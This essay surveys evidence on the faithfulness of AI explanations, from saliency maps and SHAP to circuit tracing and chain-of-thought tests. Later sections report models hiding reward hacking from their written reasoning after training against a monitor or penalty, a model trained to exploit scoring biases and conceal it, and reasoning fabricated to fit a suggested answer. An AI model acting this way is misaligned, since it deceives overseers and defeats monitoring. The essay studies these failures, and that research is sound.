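*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either can also conflict with a third measure, infidelity, which checks how well the attributions predict the effect of many different changes to the input. An auditor therefore first has to settle what the explanation implies about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to testing that, and how to combine the results. If the manufacturer makes these choices instead, it can partly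 determine which explanation passes.

Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. If a tester blacks out a haemorrhage on a scan and the stroke alert disappears, the alert may have depended on the haemorrhage, or the network may just have reacted oddly to a black square. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such a test as valid only if the developers trained the model on the kind of altered input the test uses. Someone who receives a finished network from a manufacturer can't arrange that training.

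Another remedy is to retrain the model without the inputs the explanation named and measure how much worse it performs. But *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often want explanations of models they can't access. The retrained model is also a different model, and it may reach the same decisions from other inputs.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports an experiment on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers changed each feature and compared the effect with the attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP gave a modest indication of which features mattered and almost none of the direction of their effect. For a linear classifier, the correlation between attributed importance and the size of the real effect was 0.26, where 1 would be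 perfect. For direction, it was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the classifier's own weights reached 0.41. For a neural-network classifier, the correlation for importance was 0.28, and the attributions again gave no reliable indication of direction. These figures come from changing the features only at the last word or word fragment of the text. Changing them throughout the text gave lower scores for importance.

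### Planting a known cause

Neither scrambling nor deletion compares an explanation with the correct explanation, because nobody knows what that is. Researchers can get around this by building a task in which they do know. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. In one set, the objects were a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, so a faithful map should highlight a different object for each network, even on the same image.

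The maps highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from those of an untrained network. Plain gradients passed this test, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test. That earlier failure may have come partly from the images, because a photograph with a single central object has little else to highlight, so maps of a trained and an untrained network may look alike.

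But a planted cause is usually obvious, and a method that finds it may still miss the faint, scattered patterns that a network relies on to read scans. Researchers also have to make sure the network uses the planted cause and not some other clue. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call on the field to define formally what makes an explanation correct. In their view, current explanation methods are unfit to provide quality control for machine learning.

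### Six methods on the same decision

A simpler check is to run several methods on one decision and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Among other things, they measured how many top features two methods shared and how many had the same rank in both.

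One test compared six explanation methods on a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk ratings from seven facts about each defendant. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the facts that the other ranked low. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

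Data scientists know about this problem but have no settled way to deal with it. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. They then showed a second group conflicting explanations and asked which ones they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

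Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't show which one is wrong, and possibly none is. Plain gradients and integrated gradients measure different things, so they can both be accurate and still rank the inputs differently. Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are right either, since the methods may be very similar. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently on the tabular data, but they are nearly the same calculation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

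When explanation methods disagree, a company can pick the explanation that suits it. A developer can also build a model so that its explanations hide what the model relies on. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts*, argue that most situations in which people request explanations are adversarial, because the provider and the receiver have opposing interests. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI (2025), accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but it questions whether anyone can use them securely and reliably to assess AI products.

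### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

Better software would not solve all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can't be relied on to do better than guessing on some questions about how a model's output would change if an input changed. Examples include whether a higher income would help a loan applicant and whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

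An example with two stroke models shows why. Both add up a separate contribution from each input, and they differ only in how they treat blood pressure. The baseline blood pressure is 120, and the patient's is 180.

- Model A adds half a point for each unit above 120.
- Model B adds one point for each unit from 120 to 165, then takes off one point for each unit above 165.

A blood pressure of 180 adds 30 points in both models (60 × 0.5 in A, and 45 − 15 in B), so SHAP and integrated gradients attribute 30 points to it in each. But if the patient's blood pressure were 175, her score would be 2.5 points lower in model A and 5 points higher in model B. A doctor who sees only the 30 points can't tell whether a slightly lower blood pressure would lower or raise her score.

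The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's contribution.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case in question, and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It further assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a different behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and for them the attributions do give the right answer.

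Under these assumptions, someone can always construct a pair like A and B. Suppose a user looks at an attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Let p be her chance of being right about a model whose output rises, and q her chance of being right about one whose output falls, each for the model that is worst for her. Then, whatever rule she uses,

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1.

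This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem also arises in less extreme cases. First, they analysed a family of very simple curves with one random parameter. For a certain range of baselines, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which few users care about, so the results for tables are more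 worrying.

Even given the theorem, the 30 points are a correct measure of how much the patient's blood pressure adds compared with the baseline. But it is a mistake to treat them as a prediction of what a change would do, and experts do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

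Other theoretical work is also discouraging. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for extremely simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and suggests scoring groups of inputs instead. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches the broader conclusion stated in its title.

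### Querying the model directly

The doctor could have settled her question by running the model again with a blood pressure of 175. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach: define the question precisely, then run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether an input affects the output at all, a user can try n random changes to it and see whether any of them has a noticeable effect. If the input has no effect, this test never raises a false alarm. If it does have one, the chance of detecting it is at least

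1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the largest change to the input, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For example, if L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 1% from input changes of up to 5%.

The number of runs needed rises steeply if several inputs have to change together. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. At 0.02 seconds per run, that is less than seven minutes. By the same arithmetic, a 20-pixel watermark would take about 200 million runs, or about seven weeks. The user also needs a value for L, which is hard to establish for a large network, and has to know which inputs to test. An attribution map may still help the user choose them.

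### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not show whether a decision was right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make this argument about people who want to challenge a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They count a decision as mistaken if it differs from what the applicant's data justify, given the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept.

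The usual hope is that an explanation will clash with common sense and so expose a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues test this hope on three methods, each paired with a common-sense rule:

- *Counterfactuals*: Very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted her with £30,100. If the rule holds, one of these decisions is wrong, but it could be the acceptance of the imaginary applicant.
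- *LIME*: A higher income shouldn't count against anyone. If LIME fits the model well and gives income a negative weight, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. They may still be on the right side of the lender's threshold.
- *Anchors*, a method that looks for facts that almost guarantee the output in similar cases: Some facts should be enough for approval. If the model nearly always refuses people who have those facts, it is wrong about someone similar, though perhaps not about this applicant.

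In each case, the applicant can prove only that the model makes a mistake on some application similar to hers. Most models make such mistakes, so the lender has little reason to reverse its decision. She may not be able to prove even that, because common sense about what counts as a mistake can be wrong. For example, a lender may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

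Developers, by contrast, want to find errors wherever they are. The doctors who saw that a model treated asthma as protective against pneumonia didn't need to show that it had misjudged a particular patient. The argument is strongest for individuals who want a decision reversed. It covers only some methods, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect it to hold for others.

Some researchers propose three kinds of evidence that would give a lender a reason to reverse its decision on a loan applicant. The first comes from the Rashomon effect, in which similarly accurate models reach different decisions about the same case. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Assuming her data are correct, at least 40 models are wrong whichever decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.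 Training the extra models costs money, but a hospital could use the same check on a stroke alert and ask for a second opinion when its models disagree.

The second kind of evidence is an error in the data. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such errors. If a lender's file wrongly lists a missed payment, telling the applicant that she needed a higher income won't reveal the error. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see the data the lender used and to run the model on corrected values. If the correction reverses the outcome, the lender can defend its decision only by doubting its own model. Huang and Grote also propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose, and *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right without requiring the company to disclose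 how the model works.

The third kind is evidence the model never received. If a program flags a student's essay as cheating, for example, she might have dated drafts that show she wrote it herself. Running the model again would not help her, because it has no input for the drafts. She needs a person who can look at them and overturn the decision.

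## Explaining the decisions of large language models

The systems the Royal Society discussed in 2019 mostly did one task each, such as reading retinal scans. Since then, people have begun to consult the same general-purpose model about diagnoses, legal arguments and running a business. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The ones people consult typically have billions of parameters or more. Unlike a stroke detector, a language model can also reply in fluent prose when asked why it gave an answer.

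In 2025, Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested a warning tool built on an OpenAI model over almost 40,000 patient visits. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit, showed a green, yellow or red signal, and explained its warnings in a few sentences. Penda and OpenAI reported that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. A clinician who sees a red signal has to decide whether to change the treatment, and the explanation is most of the information she has for that decision. Although the same network produces both the warning and the explanation, the explanation may not describe how the network arrived at the warning.

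Feature attribution is awkward for a large language model because the inputs may be the words of a long document, and every token of the answer is a separate output with its own attributions. Researchers have therefore concentrated on explanations drawn from the activity inside the network and from the text the model writes about its own answer.

### From activity to named features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, one number per unit. A single number means little when features share units, as they do in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the sharing. It takes the activity x at one point in the model and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions:

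x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction for one feature, each z is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that feature is present, and b is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

squared error in the rebuilt activity + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ)

The second term penalises descriptions that use many features, so most of the z's end up at zero.

The toy network, whose five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions, shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activity lies exactly along the first feature's direction, with a length of 1. The autoencoder could represent this as the first feature at a strength of 1, or as the two neighbouring features at a strength of 1.62 each, because their sideways parts cancel out. Both options rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so the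 autoencoder uses the first. This is usually right, since two rare features seldom occur together. But if the two neighbours had produced the activity, the autoencoder would still use the first feature, and its reconstruction error would still be zero.

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Early studies of small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, for example. A typical dictionary has 32 features for every unit, or 73,728 for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

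### Tracing a diagnosis

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to connect them, which they developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block of units called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes the information at each token. Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with something easier to read:

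1. Train a stand-in that predicts the output of every MLP through sparse features, much like those of an autoencoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones.
2. Run a prompt and record which features are active. Add error terms to cover whatever the stand-in gets wrong, and keep the attention patterns exactly as they were in the original model.
3. Calculate how much each feature influences each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight that connects the two. With everything else held fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up.
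4. Discard the features that contribute little. This typically removes nine-tenths of them but only a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for.
5. Group features with related meanings, by hand, and name the groups.
6. Suppress or boost a group in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The product is an attribution graph, a map of influences that runs from the words of the prompt to one token of the answer.

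*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a stand-in with 30 million features. One prompt asked which one other symptom to check for in a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model's output was "visual disturbances", a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

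The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the network. The pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure features and then those for the other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

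This is a much better explanation than a saliency map could give. It identifies a step between the symptoms and the answer, and an experiment on the original model supports it. A doctor could also find specific reasons to disagree with it, such as how little the liver results had counted. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case. They had less success with a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles, for whom the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the graph didn't show whether the model chose it by comparing the two.

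The method also partly explained why language models make things up. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he had not written. His name seems to have been familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A lawyer who asks for rulings by a famous judge might be given ones the judge never wrote, for the same reason.

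### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the network. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person also needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At two hours for 40 words, a 4,000-word patient record would take 200 hours, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the length.

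The biggest omission is that the graphs show what information attention moves between tokens but not why attention moves it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three choices, with the correct answer, 1945, listed as B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features that respond to the text after the letter B. It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, which was the step that most needed explaining. Many medical and legal questions also ask for a choice among listed options.

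The error terms leave another gap because nobody can interpret them. When the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms. The stand-in model probably did badly because such text is unusual. It may also do badly on garbled notes or a rare disease, where a doctor would most want help.

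A graph also shows only active features by default. A doctor who wants to know why the model did not suggest a stroke has to search millions of inactive features for the relevant ones and find out what suppressed them. The braking example had a milder version of this problem, when Shapley values gave no credit to the camera that had failed to respond.

Finally, the stand-in may not work the same way as the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best stand-in for a small 18-layer model on a set of prompts from which they had removed the easiest. On its own, the stand-in predicted the same next token as the model on only half of them. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match on any one prompt, but doesn't ensure that the mechanisms match. When the researchers changed a feature, the stand-in predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

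Tracing is therefore better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, the system gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature that represented these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for. They say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only "very modest" evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

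Outsiders can do this kind of work only on some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. A hospital that uses a closed model over the internet depends on the developer to examine the model's internal workings.

### Random features that score almost as well

All of this assumes that the network itself uses the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made up 3,200 features, represented them in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true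 features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. If dictionaries for real models have the same weakness, a feature for a rare drug reaction is more likely to be missing than one for headaches.

The second test resembles checking saliency maps by scrambling the network. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models but kept part of each autoencoder at, or close to, its random starting values. If the usual tests measure whether features are meaningful, these autoencoders should have failed them.

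| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the output without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one of the partly random versions, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from where it started, which leaves room for some real learning. Trained features may therefore still be meaningful, but good scores on these tests can't establish that they are, which is what researchers had been using the scores to do.

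*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that many disagreements come from mixing up different claims. A feature can have a clear meaning, or help to predict or steer what a model does, without being part of how the model normally works. Simpler tools sometimes do better. In one benchmark on making a model reply in a chosen language, a method that averages the activity for each language and takes the difference scored 84.5, while the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the use of features may not explain the whole gap.

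The survey also describes how experiments that edit a network's activity can mislead researchers. Makelov and colleagues built an edit with two components. One carried information about a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Together they changed the model's answer through a route that the model did not use before the edit. Such experiments can also miss a feature that the network does use, because if the network has two routes to the same answer, suppressing a feature on one of them may change nothing.

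The preeclampsia experiment is less exposed to this problem than most, because the researchers named their groups before measuring the effects, and the model's answer changed to one that made medical sense. Still, one could apply Korznikov and colleagues' check to circuit tracing by building a partly random stand-in and seeing whether people find equally convincing explanations in its graphs.

### The model's own account

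Asking a model how it reached an answer is far easier than tracing its circuits. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when a user asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. An explanation that a model writes after its answer is a prediction of what a good explanation would look like, so it would sound much the same whether or not it was accurate.

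Written reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer, can more reasonably be treated as an explanation because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can affect the result. If a problem takes more steps than the network can do in one pass, the text may be the only place to keep the intermediate results. But a model can write out a calculation that had no influence on its answer, or write the steps to fit an answer it already has.

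Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly, but its written reasoning gave a value starting with 0.8, as if it had. The true value is about 0.755. According to the researchers' graph of the model's internal computation, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the value in the written reasoning changed to match. When the problem required only the square root of 0.64, the model got it right whatever answer they suggested.

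Researchers usually test written reasoning without looking inside the network. Some cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such work and reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and how the chain of reasoning is built.

### Planting a hint

A more common test plants a known cause, as researchers have done with saliency maps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. The model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and ask again, with a line at the start saying that a Stanford professor thinks this option is the answer. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option, and calculate

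faithfulness = cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint / all cases in which the answer switched to it

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave six kinds of hint, from a user's opinion to an answer hidden in the question's formatting, to models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

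In a hospital, the hint might be a line in the referral letter saying that a senior consultant suspects migraine. Suppose this line changes the diagnosis from stroke to migraine, but the model's written reasoning discusses only the symptoms. The doctor would take the diagnosis for an independent second opinion, when the model had in effect repeated the consultant's guess. She might cancel a scan because two sources seemed to agree.

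*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the test is too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. All short explanations leave things out, and the hint may have influenced the answer through the steps the model wrote down, for example by making the model look harder for evidence of migraine. The text would then be accurate but incomplete. The paper also warns against checking faithfulness by searching for words, because a model may mention the professor even when the hint had no effect. These are fair points about what "faithful" means, but they wouldn't help the doctor much, because she needs to know about the consultant's line however it influenced the answer.

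Later research, described in *Lie to Me*, has started to distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how easily someone who reads the reasoning could spot what matters. A model whose reasoning seems faithful can still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors, and models from different developers vary sharply on this. *Lie to Me* also cites a study of three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, that found them substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it used only one kind of hint. Another study, by Xiong and colleagues, found that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer it shows to the user. That would matter to buyers, because a clinician may see only a tidied-up version of the draft, or none of it.

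### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google discovered a case of this by accident and described it when it released its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without properly doing the task, typically by doing something like writing a program that passes its tests because it contains the expected answers.

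Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any product. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's written reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those that were mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

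This was one small run, and a model's reasoning might change during training for other reasons. Google's best evidence against such an explanation is a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The company cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Earlier experiments at OpenAI supported the same conclusion. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. With too much of this training, the model continued reward hacking but its reasoning no longer revealed it. This is a danger in safety-critical uses because developers may have innocent reasons to train on the reasoning, such as making it shorter, politer or easier for doctors to read.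 Models also differ in how easily they can alter their reasoning on request. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

Written reasoning can still help people detect cheating. Baker and colleagues had a second language model monitor OpenAI's o3-mini for cheating on programming tasks. When the model being checked had not been trained against the monitor, the monitor could be far more effective if it read the model's reasoning than if it saw only its actions and outputs. This could work even when the monitor was the weaker model.

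The type of task probably explains part of why written reasoning is so revealing here and so unreliable in the hint experiments. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about it, but to rig a set of software tests it has to find out how they work and plan several steps, and it does much of that in the text. By the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning. If this explanation is right, written reasoning should be most informative about long, difficult tasks and least informative about quick judgements, such as whether a headache sounds like a migraine.

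How useful a model's reasoning is also depends on who reads it. Suppose a hospital's model gives 10,000 opinions a year, and a consultant's guess in the referral letter sways 1,000 of them. Suppose also that the reasoning includes the guess as a reason in 25% of those 1,000 cases and in none of the other 9,000.

| | Swayed by the guess | Not swayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the guess | 250 | 0 | 250 |
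| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 750 | 9,000 | 9,750 |

A doctor learns very little from an explanation that doesn't mention the consultant's guess. Reading it lowers the chance that the guess swayed the model's opinion only from 10% to 7.7% (750 out of 9,750). The developer, however, has 250 examples of this fault, which is enough to reveal it. He can then test for it directly by running the model on the same letters with the consultant's line removed.

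The developer can do this only if someone saves the model's reasoning and reads it. He also can't assume that next year's version will mention the guess as often. If the mentions fall from 250 to 100, the model may have stopped relying on the consultant's guess, or training may have taught it to leave the guess out of its reasoning. He would have to repeat the test with the line removed to find out which.

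## How people use explanations when they decide

A faithful explanation helps a patient only if a doctor uses it well. Suppose a stroke alert comes with a heatmap of the scan. The doctor first has to notice the map, which she may not do if she is busy and already suspects a stroke. Then she has to understand that a bright patch marks a region that influenced the alert, though she might think it means the network detected a clot there. Next she has to weigh the map against her own reading of the scan and any information the system didn't have, such as the patient's history of migraine. Finally she has to accept or override the alert. She may accept it even if she doubts it, because she would have to defend her decision if she overrode it and was wrong.

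Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Ideally, an explanation would reduce both errors.

### Trust, understanding and reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. To measure understanding, they can ask people to predict the model's output before they see it. For reliance on numerical advice, a common measure is

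weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If a sonographer first estimates a pregnancy at 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and settles on 23, she has given the model's advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

Giving a model's advice a high weight is good only if the advice is good. Nicolson and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate if a person relied on the model when its estimate was better than the person's own, or didn't rely on it when its estimate was worse.

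In one study, ten British clinicians estimated the length of pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of images from the training data. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 with the explanation, but this further drop could easily be chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be chance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

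Individual clinicians differed widely from the averages. With explanations, one clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors than before. Age, experience and prior views on AI didn't predict who would benefit, although with ten people only a very strong pattern would have shown up.

Explanations made these clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model. Other researchers have found that explanations increase trust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians reported trusting and understanding a model more with all three types of explanation tested. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found a positive link between explanations and trust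 in four of seven medical imaging studies. A manufacturer may be able to use such results to predict whether doctors will like a product, but not whether they will make better diagnoses with it.

### Clear models and odd apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, while others saw a black box. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

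The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers made up one test apartment with three bathrooms and only one bedroom, so the predicted price was much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who saw a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

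People who saw the two-fact formula understood the model well enough to predict its outputs better than the other groups could. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. This was true even in the first experiment, where they said they had more confidence in the model.

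The last two experiments suggest that people were too busy with the formula to notice the unusual apartments. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for people who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments.

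The people who priced apartments online were members of the public, paid a couple of dollars to take part. The doctors who noticed that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective had medical knowledge and could study the model before anyone used it on patients. A readable model may therefore be very useful to its developers but still distract the person making each decision.

### Heatmaps on biased diagnoses

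Most explanations of medical AI decisions go to clinicians who are looking at one patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. Its 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail.

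The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
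| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
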